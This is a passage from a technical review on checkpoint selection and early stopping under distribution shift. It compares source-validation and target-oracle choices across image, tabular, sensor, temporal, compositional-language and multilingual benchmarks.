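A gap of 2 pp is as large as some of the improvements that the corrections produced. If a researcher picks checkpoints for a new method with target labels and for older methods on source data, the new method could appear 2 pp better on image data without being better. On tabular data, the false improvement could be 8 pp. Garg and colleagues conclude that later papers should state which early-stopping criterion they used.

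The figures for tabular and text data are based on much less evidence than the figure for images. The released code lists 13 image datasets but only two text and two tabular ones (17 in total, though the study used 14). An average gap of 8 pp over two datasets can come from a gap of 15 pp on one and almost none on the other, so a developer with a different table of customer or patient records may lose much more or less than 8 pp.

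### Should the gap have grown?

The convexity argument covers straight lines away from the source, whereas each RLSbench draw goes in a random direction. Averaging over many draws restores the pattern. Lowering the Dirichlet multiplier keeps the mean fixed and spreads the draws out in a way that cannot reduce the average of any convex function, and G is convex. In the earlier example with checkpoints at epochs 5, 10, 20 and 40 and two equally common classes, the average gap over all possible draws is:

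| Multiplier | Average G |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 pp |
| 3 | 0.9 pp |
| 1 | 2.3 pp |
| 0.5 | 3.2 pp |

At a multiplier of 0.5, a draw that is 60% class 0 still has a gap of zero. But most draws are far more lopsided, so the average gap rises.

The growth is therefore more surprising for some methods than for others. For source-only training, one of the released scripts loads models already trained on the source and evaluates them at every multiplier. The trajectory stays fixed, so with enough draws, the part of the gap that comes from class proportions had to grow on average (before any reweighting, which changes the classifier for each target). Alignment and self-training produce a new trajectory for each target, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the gap will grow. The gap grew for every method on images and tables, which is a real finding for alignment and self-training.

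### Why might the corrections close the gap on text?

Garg and colleagues don't explain this result. What follows is an interpretation.

Two checkpoints can differ in how well they separate the classes, or only in the score threshold they use to choose between them. Suppose checkpoints A and B give each example the same score as each other, with higher scores pointing to class 1. Within each class, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for class 0 and 2 for class 1. Checkpoint A predicts class 1 for scores above 1.0, and checkpoint B for scores above 1.5. The classes are equally common in the source, but class 0 makes up 90% of the target.

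| Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| B | 81.2% | 90.9% | 92.3% |

Source validation selects checkpoint A. Before reweighting, the oracle selects B, and the accuracy gap G is 6.8 percentage points. B does better on the target only because its higher cut-off suits data dominated by class 0. Reweighting with the correct class proportions raises both cut-offs by about 1.1, which removes B's advantage. A is then the better checkpoint on the target too, so G is zero.

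If the checkpoints of a text model differ mainly in this way, the corrections should remove most of the gap at every severity, which fits the near-constant gap Garg and colleagues found after correction. Such a difference is also plausible because the code builds the text models on DistilBERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so fine-tuning may change its features less than it changes the final decision.

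Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. According to the scripts, six of the 11 image datasets they cover also use pretrained networks, and the gap on images persisted. A small number of distinct checkpoints in the text runs wouldn't be enough to explain it either, because the gap should then have been small before the corrections as well.

On image and tabular data, some checkpoints may separate the target classes better than others. Reweighting changes how readily a classifier predicts each class, but it cannot add a feature that the classifier lacks. If the checkpoint from epoch 10 relies on an object's shape and the one from epoch 40 relies on a background common only in the source, the epoch 10 checkpoint will remain better on the target after any adjustment for class proportions.

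The estimates of the proportions may also be wrong. RLLS assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, and relaxed label shift breaks that assumption. For example, the earlier classifier, with recalls of 0.90 and 0.80, might see its recall for class 0 fall to 0.75 on the target because that class has changed. If class 0 makes up 80% of the target, the classifier will predict it for 64% of examples, and the estimator will infer a share of 63%. The correction then moves the cut-off too little, and checkpoints that already favour class 0 keep some of their advantage.

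This may be a larger problem for tabular data. One of the tabular models in the code is a small network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, and it appears to start from random parameters. With so few inputs, a change in the meaning of one could affect every prediction. But this is a guess, and two datasets are too few to test it. A better test would keep the corrections but use the true class proportions instead of the estimated ones, which the code allows. If the gap on tabular data then disappeared, bad estimates would be the cause. If it stayed at 8 pp, the checkpoints must differ in a way that reweighting cannot fix.

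### Which target examples the oracle used

Garg and colleagues split each source and target dataset into 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. They discard the labels in the target training split, so the only labelled target data is in the evaluation split. They therefore almost certainly chose the oracle's checkpoints on the same examples they used to compute its final score. The released data loader has a default training fraction of 0.8, but that alone doesn't confirm this overlap.

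If so, part of the measured gap is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good its checkpoint is. Luck might also explain part of why the gap grows as the shift becomes more severe. To build a target in which 95% of examples belong to one class without repeating any, a researcher has to discard most examples of the other classes, and accuracy is noisier on the smaller set that remains.

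The text results limit this objection, because the oracle would have had the same kind of luck there after the corrections, yet its advantage was negligible. Luck probably can't explain the 8 pp gap on tabular data unless the evaluation sets were tiny. The whole gap on images is only about 2 pp, so luck could account for a substantial share of it.

### What remains to be measured

Garg and colleagues don't explain why the gap is four times as large on tables as on images, or separate the part caused by class proportions from the part caused by changes within each class. Their design could separate the two, because the condition with the original proportions gives a starting gap for each pair. Subtracting it from the gap at each multiplier would show how much the new proportions add. If the gap was already large in the original condition, the Dirichlet draws would account for little of it.

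No later study appears to have repeated the comparison across graded severities. Garg and colleagues released their code, logs and models, which makes a replication easier. For people with limited computing power, they recommend four image datasets (CIFAR-10, Entity13, Living17 and VisDA) and one tabular dataset (Retiring Adults) that capture their main findings. A replication on these five could check the gaps that grew with severity on images and tabular data, but not the most puzzling result, which was that the gap closed on text.

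## How large is the gap when the inputs come from new devices, body positions or later times?

In a benchmark of 410,400 experiments on smartphone motion data, Napoli and Borin found that choosing checkpoints on source data instead of target data lowered accuracy by at least 2 percentage points when the target was a new dataset, and by at least 5.6 points when the sensor was on a new part of the body. The evidence for data from later times is less direct. It shows how much a model's results depend on which past data the developer holds out, but not how much better they would be with a checkpoint chosen on target data.

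### The smartphone experiments

The task is to recognise what someone is doing, such as sitting, running or climbing stairs, from three seconds of accelerometer and gyroscope readings. Each model labels data from the one domain left out of its training. In the cross-dataset scenario, the domains are six datasets that differ in their users, phones and recording procedures, and partly in where people carried the phone. In the cross-position scenario, the domains are four places where the same people wore sensors in a single collection: the shin, thigh, waist and upper arm.

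Napoli and Borin converted all recordings to the same units and sampling rate, so a model can't fail merely because one dataset uses different units. Each activity is equally common in the target data, so class proportions, the main thing RLSbench varied, are an unlikely cause of the gap. The source validation examples come from people who are not in the training examples, so source validation tests how a checkpoint handles new people, but not how it handles a new position or dataset.

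They trained each of four network architectures with all 260 combinations of 13 training objectives, five ways of setting the initial parameters, and four versions of the network (the original and three modifications). The baseline uses the standard objective, random initial parameters and the original network.

### How far apart are the domains?

Napoli and Borin measured the severity of a shift by how easily a simple classifier can tell the two domains apart. They took equal numbers of examples from each domain and trained logistic regression on the frequencies in the signals to predict which domain an example came from. If the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples is a, the separability is 2a − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

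Separability averaged 0.814 between datasets and 0.912 between body positions, which correspond to accuracies of 90.7% and 95.6%. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.94 across pairs of datasets and from 0.86 to 0.95 across pairs of positions.

This measure has a simple relation to the total variation distance, TV. Let B be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to domain 1, and let P₁(B) and P₂(B) be the probabilities of B in the two domains. With equal numbers of examples,

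a = ½ [P₁(B) + 1 − P₂(B)], so 2a − 1 = P₁(B) − P₂(B) ≤ TV

Ignoring sampling error, the average TV between two body positions is at least 0.912. The earlier bound on the selection gap, G ≤ 2 TV, is useless at such distances because it allows any gap up to 100 pp.

High separability need not mean a harmful shift. A classifier could recognise a dataset by a faint sensor hum unrelated to the activities, and separability would be 1 even if the hum had no effect on any checkpoint's predictions. Separability also does not depend on labels, so it would not reveal a change in p(y|x), such as the same signal corresponding to walking when the sensor is on the waist and to climbing stairs when it is on the shin.

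Across all 28 pairs of domains, mean separability was 0.912 when only the body position changed, 0.781 when only the data collection changed, and 0.876 when both changed, which is lower than for position alone. These averages call for caution because they cover different pairs, and all the position-only pairs come from a single collection, whose peculiarities may have raised the 0.912 figure.

### The gains under each choice

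Three parts of the training pipeline can differ from plain training: the objective, the initial parameters and the network's design. For each number of changed parts, Napoli and Borin took the ten best combinations for each architecture. They calculated the average gain over plain training twice, once with checkpoints chosen on source data and once with the oracle's checkpoints from the same runs.

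| Shift | Parts changed | Gain, source choice | Gain, oracle choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | One | +0.82 pp | +1.42 pp | 0.60 pp |
| New dataset | Two | +2.53 pp | +3.53 pp | 1.00 pp |
| New dataset | Three | +2.31 pp | +4.31 pp | 2.00 pp |
| New position | One | +1.38 pp | +3.35 pp | 1.97 pp |
| New position | Two | +2.14 pp | +6.48 pp | 4.34 pp |
| New position | Three | +2.00 pp | +7.61 pp | 5.61 pp |

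With all three parts changed, source validation recovered about 53% of the oracle's gain on new datasets and 26% on new positions. Changing the third part slightly lowered the gain under source choice but raised it under oracle choice. The more elaborate pipelines seem to have produced better checkpoints that source validation then missed. (As with RLSbench, some of the oracle's extra gain may be luck.)

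Napoli and Borin don't say which plain-training checkpoint is the baseline for the oracle's gain, so the last column may not equal G. If both gains are relative to plain training with its source-chosen checkpoint, the difference between them is the average G. If the oracle's gain is relative to plain training with an oracle checkpoint, the difference is G minus the gap for plain training. That gap can't be negative, so G would be at least as large as the difference. In either case, 2.00 and 5.61 pp are lower bounds on the gap they measured.

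The ten combinations were picked by the target accuracy of their source-chosen checkpoints. This probably makes the gap look smaller too, because it favours cases where source validation happened to choose well. A developer could not pick these ten without target labels, so the gains under source choice are also optimistic. There are 144 ways to change all three parts but only 19 ways to change one, so some of the growth in the gains comes from having more candidates.

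### When the choice reverses a verdict

For ResNet-SE-5, a convolutional network, the way checkpoints were chosen determined whether three-part pipelines beat plain training. On new datasets, the best of these pipelines were 1.03 pp worse than plain training when checkpoints were chosen on source data, but 2.80 pp better when they were chosen on target data (the oracle).

The significance of the reversal also depends on how the plain-training baseline's checkpoints were chosen, which is unstated. If only the pipelines received oracle checkpoints, chosen on target data, the comparison was unfair to plain training, which might have gained just as much from them. If both received them, source validation did reverse the ranking. Either way, the pipelines' runs contained checkpoints at least 3.8 pp better on the target than the ones source validation kept.

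With another architecture, IMU-Transformer, the three-part pipelines helped under either choice. They gained 7.05 pp under source choice and 9.09 pp under oracle choice on new datasets, and 5.77 and 8.54 pp on new positions. The difference between the two choices therefore grew only from 2.0 pp on new datasets to 2.8 pp on new positions. If the overall averages weight the four architectures equally, the other three had an average difference of about 6.6 pp on new positions. A developer therefore can't assume that an average gap applies to their own network.

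The oracle consistently selected earlier checkpoints than source validation did. For TS2Vec, source validation selected a checkpoint at step 4,700 on average, the earliest of the four architectures, while the oracle selected one at step 3,500. For the other three, source validation stopped at about step 6,200 to 6,800 on average. If target accuracy only fluctuated at random around a constant level, the best of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints would fall near step 5,000 on average, so TS2Vec's 3,500 points to a real early peak. Label shift can move the best stopping point in either direction, but in these experiments source validation usually stopped too late.

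### Does the gap grow with separability?

The gap was larger for new positions, the more separable shift, in every row of the table. This would be consistent with separability measuring severity, but two scenarios are too few to show how the gap changes with severity, and these two also differ in other ways. The model learns from five source domains in one and only three in the other. Plain training reaches a target accuracy of about 68% on new datasets and 48% on new positions, so a better checkpoint could correct more errors on new positions. RLSbench avoided such differences by varying the severity for the same pairs of domains.

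The existing runs could provide a better test. There are ten target domains (six datasets and four body positions). Plotting each domain's selection gap against its separability from its own sources would give ten points instead of two, and comparing points within a scenario would hold the number of sources fixed.

*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) applied both choices to a wider range of wearable-sensor data, including muscle signals. It trained 88,320 networks with 16 methods and two architectures, on shifts between people, body positions, datasets and times. The oracle's choice was nearly 2 pp more accurate on average. But this oracle, like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's, chose among hyperparameter settings (up to 20 per method), so the figure is not an estimate of G. It is also weak evidence about body positions, because six of the 11 tasks involve new people and only one involves a new position.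 The paper does not report the gap separately for each kind of shift.

In these results, choosing the checkpoint on target data (the oracle) instead of source hold-out data changed the accuracies more than the ranking of methods, which stayed largely the same. With a convolutional network, for example, the same method ranked first under both choices, while plain training rose from 11th to 8th under the oracle.

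Distance measurements by Lu and colleagues show that the ranking of shifts by severity can depend on the measure. They used one dataset, in which eight people wore sensors on five parts of the body, for both a new-person and a new-position task. The positions were 2.5 times as far apart as the groups of people (0.73 against 0.29) by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two samples. But the groups of people were further apart (8.8 against 5.5) by earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The inputs also differed, with 45 sensor channels per example in one task and nine in the other, and the researchers note that such distances depend on the number of dimensions. A severity curve therefore needs one measure applied to comparable inputs.

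### Later times: which past data should the developer hold out?

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight timestamped tabular datasets from applications like predicting house prices or delivery times, where a model trained on past records is used on future ones. They trained on the oldest records, used a later block for tuning and early stopping, and tested on the latest. For comparison, they also split the records at random into sets of the same sizes. Models generally scored better on the random test sets, and the ranking of methods changed. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had a larger lead on several random test sets than on the corresponding later ones.

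The size of this effect varies greatly. The usual metric is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In *Aeolus* (2025), a study of flight delays, random splits raised AUC by an average of 0.057 across seven models. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports a rise of about 0.014 when predicting ad clicks from one start date, and a change of less than 0.001 from another.

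These comparisons concern the test set and follow the principle, stated in *Beyond IID* (2026), that test data should resemble the data the model will be used on. Rubachev and colleagues applied the same principle to validation by holding out the most recent past data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that this can make the final model worse.

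The experiment kept the later test sets and changed only how the earlier records were divided into training and validation data. Across 11 methods, a random division improved the results by an average of 2.17% over the usual time-based one. This is a relative change in AUC or, when the model predicts a number, in root mean squared error, so it cannot be compared with the percentage-point gaps above. The experiment also has no oracle, because it only compares different kinds of source hold-out data with each other.

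### Why a random split can rival a time-based one

The most recent records are valuable for both training and validation, but with a single split, each record can be used for only one. Suppose a company has records from January to December and will use its model from the following January. Developers would usually train on January to October and validate on November and December, so the model never learns from the two latest months. A random split leaves most of the records from those months in the training set.

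Cai and Ye isolated the effects with three models. In each comparison the test set stayed the same.

| Change | What stayed fixed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more recent records | Validation set | +1.62% |
| Validate at a distance from the training period closer to that of the test set | Training set | +0.59% |
| Validate on records from before the training period instead of after it | Training set | −0.91% |

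The 0.59% figure is the most relevant to checkpoint selection, because the models were trained on the same records and only the validation set changed. It reflects both the choice of hyperparameters and the stopping point. TabM, which averages several networks, improved by 0.83%, but about three-quarters of that came from the house-price dataset. On delivery times, all three models got slightly worse.

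Training on newer records improved the results more than validating on older ones worsened them. Cai and Ye therefore propose reversing the usual order. In the example, the company would validate on January and February and train on March to December. The validation records then fall just outside the training period, as the future records will, but before it rather than after it. This split improved the results by 2.18% on average, almost exactly as much as the random split did.

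The reversed split also gave more stable results than the random split. Compared with the usual time-based split, it raised the standard deviation of the results by 17% on average, while the random split raised it by 154%. The 154% figure exaggerates the problem for neural networks, because about 107 of those points came from three tree-based methods whose results had barely varied under the time-based split. For the simplest neural network, the random split raised the standard deviation by only 2%, compared with 30% for the reversed split. The random-split figure also includes variation between three random divisions, which the reversed split does not have.

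The gains from a random split vary widely between datasets. XGBoost improved by 1.79% on average, but all of this came from house prices and online offers, and the effects on the other six datasets roughly cancelled out. On loan defaults, its AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.845. House prices and online offers are also the datasets whose records are spread least evenly over time, so a company with more evenly spread records has less reason to abandon a time-based split than the average gain suggests.

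### Time is not a severity scale

Models do not always do worse on later data. Rubachev and colleagues found that errors tended to rise over time for insurance sales and house prices, while predictions of loan defaults seemed to improve. They point out that later records may contain less noise, in which case a model trained on records from the later period would have done even better. For restaurant cooking times, errors rose at particular times of day.

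Cai and Ye found weekly and yearly cycles when they measured distances between records from different dates. Records from a Monday can be more like those from the previous Monday than those from the day before, so the most recent validation data may be a poor substitute for the target data, even when the target period begins the next day.

Even a validation set whose inputs match the target data can favour the wrong checkpoint. According to *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), shifts over time in tabular data are mostly concept shift, a change in p(y|x). For example, an unchanged flat may sell for more next year. A validation set with the same mix of flats as next year's market but last year's prices will favour the checkpoint that best predicts last year's prices.

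## What happens when source accuracy levels off while target accuracy keeps moving?

After a network reaches 100% accuracy on the source validation set, training still changes its parameters, so target accuracy may keep rising or start to fall while source accuracy stays the same. If the oracle's checkpoint is among those that tie for the best source accuracy, the gap depends entirely on how the developer breaks the tie. Suppose ten checkpoints all score 100% on the source, and their target accuracy rises in equal steps from 40% to 85%. The gap is 45 pp if the developer keeps the earliest checkpoint, 22.5 pp on average for a random one, and zero for the latest. If target accuracy falls from 85% to 40% instead, the gap is zero for the earliest checkpoint and 45 pp for the latest.

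Near-ties in source accuracy between checkpoints are common even when that accuracy is well below 100%. In the 540 runs that Liu and colleagues examined, an average of 3.9 of the 51 checkpoints were within 0.5 pp of the best source accuracy, and 9.7 were within 1 pp. They tried choosing, from the checkpoints within 0.5 pp of the best, the one that gave the most reliable probabilities on source data, which changed the choice in 264 runs. Mean target accuracy barely changed (from 61.4% to 61.5%), but target accuracy fell in 118 runs, by at least 1 pp in 76 of them.

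### Halting a run or choosing from it afterwards

Unlike post-hoc selection, patience-based stopping prevents later checkpoints from ever existing. If patience halts a run at step h when it could have continued to step n, the loss compared with the full run has two parts:

[best A_T up to n − best A_T up to h] + [best A_T up to h − A_T(s)]

Even with target labels, no selector can recover the accuracy lost by stopping training too early. If a researcher stops training based on source validation and then uses the oracle to choose among the existing checkpoints, the measured G includes only the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong checkpoint. It can be close to zero even if the run ended far too early.

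As Apicella and colleagues define patience, only a strict improvement restarts the count. A run that reaches 100% validation accuracy will therefore stop after the set number of checks, regardless of how target accuracy is changing. Post-hoc selection would keep the same checkpoint if it breaks ties in favour of the earliest, but the later checkpoints would still be saved and available to a better selection method.

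Apicella and colleagues compared the two procedures on the same runs. They trained every network for the full number of epochs, then used the recorded scores to find where early stopping with a patience of 20 epochs would have halted it. The table covers small networks trained on 26 tabular datasets with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. It gives the 95th percentile of the relative gap, so one run in 20 lost more than this share of its best test score. Macro-F1 averages the per-class scores, counting rare classes as much as common ones.

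| Test metric | Validation score used | Post-hoc selection | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy loss | 31.2% | 33.5% |

The metric was the better guide for choosing a checkpoint from a full run, but the loss was better for deciding when to halt, probably because accuracy moves in jumps. The smallest dataset has 1,000 examples, which leaves about 135 for validation, so accuracy can only change in steps of 0.74 pp and may easily go 20 epochs without a new record. The loss can improve by any amount, however small. A developer could use the loss to decide when to halt and the metric to choose a checkpoint, a combination that Apicella and colleagues suggest for future work.

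The worst case was image classifiers trained with C-Loss, a loss designed to be less sensitive to outliers. With macro-F1 as the validation score, the 95th percentile was 3.7% under post-hoc selection and 97.2% under patience. Some of these runs must have stopped when the network had learned almost nothing. But stopping early occasionally helped. When C-Loss was the validation score for the tabular networks trained with cross-entropy, the accuracy figure fell from 19.3% to 16.3%.

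These experiments involve no distribution shift, and a patience of 20 epochs is very short for runs of up to 20,000. A longer patience would make the two procedures more similar, and they become identical when the patience equals the length of the run.

### Late improvement

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reports a large loss of accuracy from early stopping under distribution shift. The paper uses COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas. The source validation sentences resemble the training sentences, while the 21,000 target sentences combine familiar elements in new ways and nest them more deeply. The longest target sentence has 61 tokens (words or punctuation marks), compared with 22 in training. This is covariate shift because the sentences change but the correct formula for a given sentence doesn't.

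In the original COGS experiments, a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached a target accuracy of 35%. The source validation score was checked every 500 steps, and training stopped after five checks without improvement, only 2,500 steps after the best score. Csordás and colleagues trained for a fixed 50,000 steps and marked where that rule would have stopped training. In some configurations, target accuracy at that point was less than half of its final value.

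They then switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, and accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. Their best model reached 81%, but it also used a different learning rate, training objective and scaling of the word and position embeddings. Training longer therefore accounted for about 30 of the 46 percentage points gained. That figure is uncertain because the original setup was very sensitive to the random seed. With early stopping on, changing the seed from 1 to 2 gave an accuracy of 2.5%.

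Source validation couldn't have identified the better models even after full training. Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the vectors, and all three reached 100% accuracy on source validation but 62%, 78% and 80% on target data.

A fixed training budget can also be too short. Models in an earlier study trained for 25 epochs on PCFG, a dataset of list operations. Csordás and colleagues trained theirs for about 237 epochs, and accuracy rose from 50% to 65% on longer sequences and from 72% to 87% on new combinations of operations.

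Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, studied tasks in which two rules fit the training data equally well. One task is to put a verb into the form that agrees with its subject. Another is to turn a statement into a question. For "The dog can swim", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the right answer, and so does moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that has barked can swim", only the second rule gives the right answer, because the question should begin with "Can" and the first auxiliary is "has". The training sentences don't distinguish the rules, so a network that has learned the wrong one can still score 100% on source validation.

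They trained networks of five depths for 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each depth. For the best depth, average target accuracy was:

| Task | Stopped on source validation | After the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | Below 40% | Just under 90% |
| Inflecting verbs | Below 50% | Just under 80% |

The paper calls this late improvement "structural grokking", after earlier work in which test accuracy rose long after training accuracy had levelled off. Previous studies had stopped training based on source validation accuracy and concluded that Transformers fail these tests.

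Even with longer training, very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never passed 80% accuracy on the target. Identifying the best depth also required target results, so a developer with only source data might have trained a network for 300,000 steps without improving its target accuracy.

Murty and colleagues measured how closely a tree that combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences could approximate the networks' internal computations. This score needs no target examples, and it was highest at the network depths that generalised best. But it rose over time at every depth, including those that failed to generalise, and they did not test it as a way of choosing checkpoints within a run.

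Both studies show that most of a run's improvement in target accuracy can come after source accuracy levels off. They used small networks trained from scratch on artificial datasets. Their accuracies are historical and don't indicate how well current language models handle grammar.

### Rising loss, rising success

A developer with labelled target data can also choose the wrong checkpoint by using loss to compare checkpoints. Csordás and colleagues found that target loss and target accuracy rose together on COGS and on a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries. They split the database questions into those the network answered correctly at some point in training and those it never did. Loss on the first group fell towards zero, but loss on the second grew enough to raise the total.

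Suppose a checkpoint gets 40 of 100 examples right with a loss of 0.5 each and the other 60 wrong with a loss of 2 each. Its average loss is 1.4. A later checkpoint gets 50 right with a loss of 0.1 each and 50 wrong with a loss of 5 each, for an average of 2.55. The later checkpoint is 10 percentage points more accurate, but an oracle that minimises loss would choose the earlier one.

The same divergence appears in language-model agents. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to act in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent reads descriptions and types commands. They trained the models on a scripted expert's successful runs on three types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. They held out three other types, such as heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere.

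For Llama 3.1 8B, validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose, while success on both seen and unseen task types could keep improving over 50 epochs. Ferraz and colleagues therefore trained for a fixed number of epochs, 10 in ALFWorld and 30 in a second environment, instead of stopping on validation loss. They recommend considering longer runs when performance on unseen tasks matters most.

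One plausible reason for the divergence is that the loss penalises every word that differs from the expert's commands, whereas success only requires finishing the task within 50 commands. An agent that opens the cupboards in a different order from the expert has a higher loss but may still find the mug.

Success on seen tasks would not have been a much better guide. After 10 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, another model, Ministral 3-8B, completed 72 of 73 tasks of the seen types but only 21 of 61 of the unseen types. A better checkpoint could complete at most one more seen task, so its score on those tasks would barely differ.

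Ferraz and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. Some runs had sharp late drops in success. On 61 tasks, a success rate of 34% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so some of the movement between checkpoints is noise. Keeping the last checkpoint of a long run is therefore risky.

### Late decline and drift

Target accuracy can also fall while source accuracy holds steady or rises. In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) studied multilingual BERT, which is pre-trained on text in many languages. Researchers fine-tune it on labelled English examples, then apply it to other languages without further labels. They usually chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on English validation data.

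Keung and colleagues repeated this ten times with different random seeds on MLDoc, a document classification dataset. The accuracy of the chosen checkpoints varied by 0.9 pp on English validation data (96.8% to 97.7%), by 15 pp on French test documents (63.4% to 78.4%), and by between 4.6 and 7.6 pp on each of the other six languages. Four previously published papers that used the same model and dataset reported English accuracies within 1 pp of each other, but their Japanese accuracies differed by up to 16.7 pp.

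The 15 percentage point difference comes from comparing ten runs, so it is not a selection gap. Part of it may be due to differences between the runs rather than the choice of checkpoint. But Keung and colleagues also found that target accuracy swung by several percentage points within a single run after English accuracy had levelled off.

To test whether English validation accuracy could track these swings, they measured directional agreement. They drew random pairs of checkpoints whose target test accuracy differed by at least 0.5 pp, then counted how often English validation accuracy changed in the same direction. An uninformative score would agree about half the time. They repeated this with validation data in the target language. The second dataset in the table, XNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

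| Dataset and test language | Agreement with English validation | Agreement with target-language validation |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, French | 88% | 87% |
| XNLI, Spanish | 76% | 78% |
| MLDoc, French | 57% | 97% |
| MLDoc, Japanese | 42% | 98% |
| XNLI, Swahili | 44% | 87% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 42% | 93% |
| XNLI, Turkish | 35% | 85% |

Hindi was also below 50% on XNLI. The high values in the last column rule out noisy test sets as the explanation. Below 50%, target accuracy falls more often than it rises when English accuracy rises, so a developer would do better to pick the checkpoint with the lower English score of the two.

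Values just below 50% may partly reflect ties, since two checkpoints can have the same English accuracy. If ties count as disagreements and 16% of pairs tie, an uninformative score would produce 42% agreement. That many ties is conceivable for MLDoc, where the validation set has only 1,000 documents and accuracy moves in steps of 0.1 pp. The Turkish result is harder to explain this way because it would require 30% ties on a validation set of 2,500 examples.

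Directional agreement also doesn't measure how much accuracy a bad choice of checkpoint loses. Turkish had the lowest agreement, yet its accuracy varied by only 1.6 pp across the ten runs, while French on MLDoc had 57% agreement and varied by 15 pp. When Keung and colleagues took the best of the ten runs under each rule, the oracle beat English validation by 2.0 pp on Thai and by only 0.1 pp on Vietnamese. English validation can therefore select a nearly optimal checkpoint in a lucky run, but a developer without target labels can't tell which run that is.

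Keung and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, meaning that fine-tuning on English alone gradually erases some of what the model had learned about other languages. This explanation fits the Japanese and Turkish results, where accuracy fell as English training continued. XNLI strengthens the case because its test sentences are translations of the same English originals, so differences in content can't be the cause. But Keung and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by mixing some of the multilingual pretraining text into the fine-tuning data to see whether the decline stopped.

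### Writing in another language

The problem also affects models that write text. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5 on English examples and tested it in Spanish, German, French and Chinese. They scored its output with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average drop in ROUGE-L compared with choosing the checkpoint on labelled target-language data.

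| Task | Chosen on English validation data | Chosen by lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.23 points | 0.85 points |
| Completing stories | 4.88 points | 0.58 points |

The losses under English validation are about 13% and 16% of the average score. They were largest for Chinese, at 5.9 and 7.8 points.

The last column comes from a rule that needs pairs of translated sentences but no examples of the task in the target language. Li and Murray found that fine-tuning on one language makes a network's representations of a sentence and its translation more alike. This helps in classification, where both sentences should get the same label. But when the task is to generate text, a network that barely distinguishes the two languages may answer a Chinese prompt in English. Li and Murray therefore keep the checkpoint where the representations are least similar. Because similarity tended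 to rise during fine-tuning, the rule will probably favour early checkpoints.

### Which way will the error run?

Neither training longer nor stopping sooner helps in every case. Longer training would have helped on COGS and the grammar tasks but hurt accuracy on Japanese and Turkish. In the smartphone experiments, the oracle checkpoints were consistently earlier than those selected by source validation.

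Whether a network was pre-trained does not reliably predict how its target accuracy will change late in training. Multilingual BERT and mT5 started with knowledge of many languages, which training on English alone could erode. The ALFWorld agents were pre-trained too, but they could still improve on unseen tasks long after their validation loss began to rise. The networks for COGS and the grammar tasks started with random parameters, so they could lose only what they had learned in the same run. That kind of loss can still be severe. Csordás and colleagues also trained from scratch, and the accuracy of some of their Transformers on PCFG suddenly fell to zero and never recovered. A developer who had kept only the last checkpoint would have had a useless model and no earlier one to go back to.

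## Does a model that scores higher on source data usually score higher on the target?

A model that scores higher on source data usually scores higher on the target too, if the models being compared range from poor to excellent. Source accuracy predicts target accuracy much less reliably among the late checkpoints of one run, whose source scores are nearly equal. Most of the research compares models that vary widely in quality, and it provides the best argument for source validation.

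### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared source and target accuracy for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, and on many pairs of datasets the points fell close to a rising straight line.

The line is straightest after a probit transformation of both axes. This replaces each accuracy with the point at which a standard normal distribution reaches that cumulative probability, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transformation stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% covers about the same distance as a rise from 50% to 64%. It preserves the order of models, so it doesn't affect which one a developer would choose.

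The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed target scores that the line accounts for.

| Source data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
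| ImageNet (larger photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

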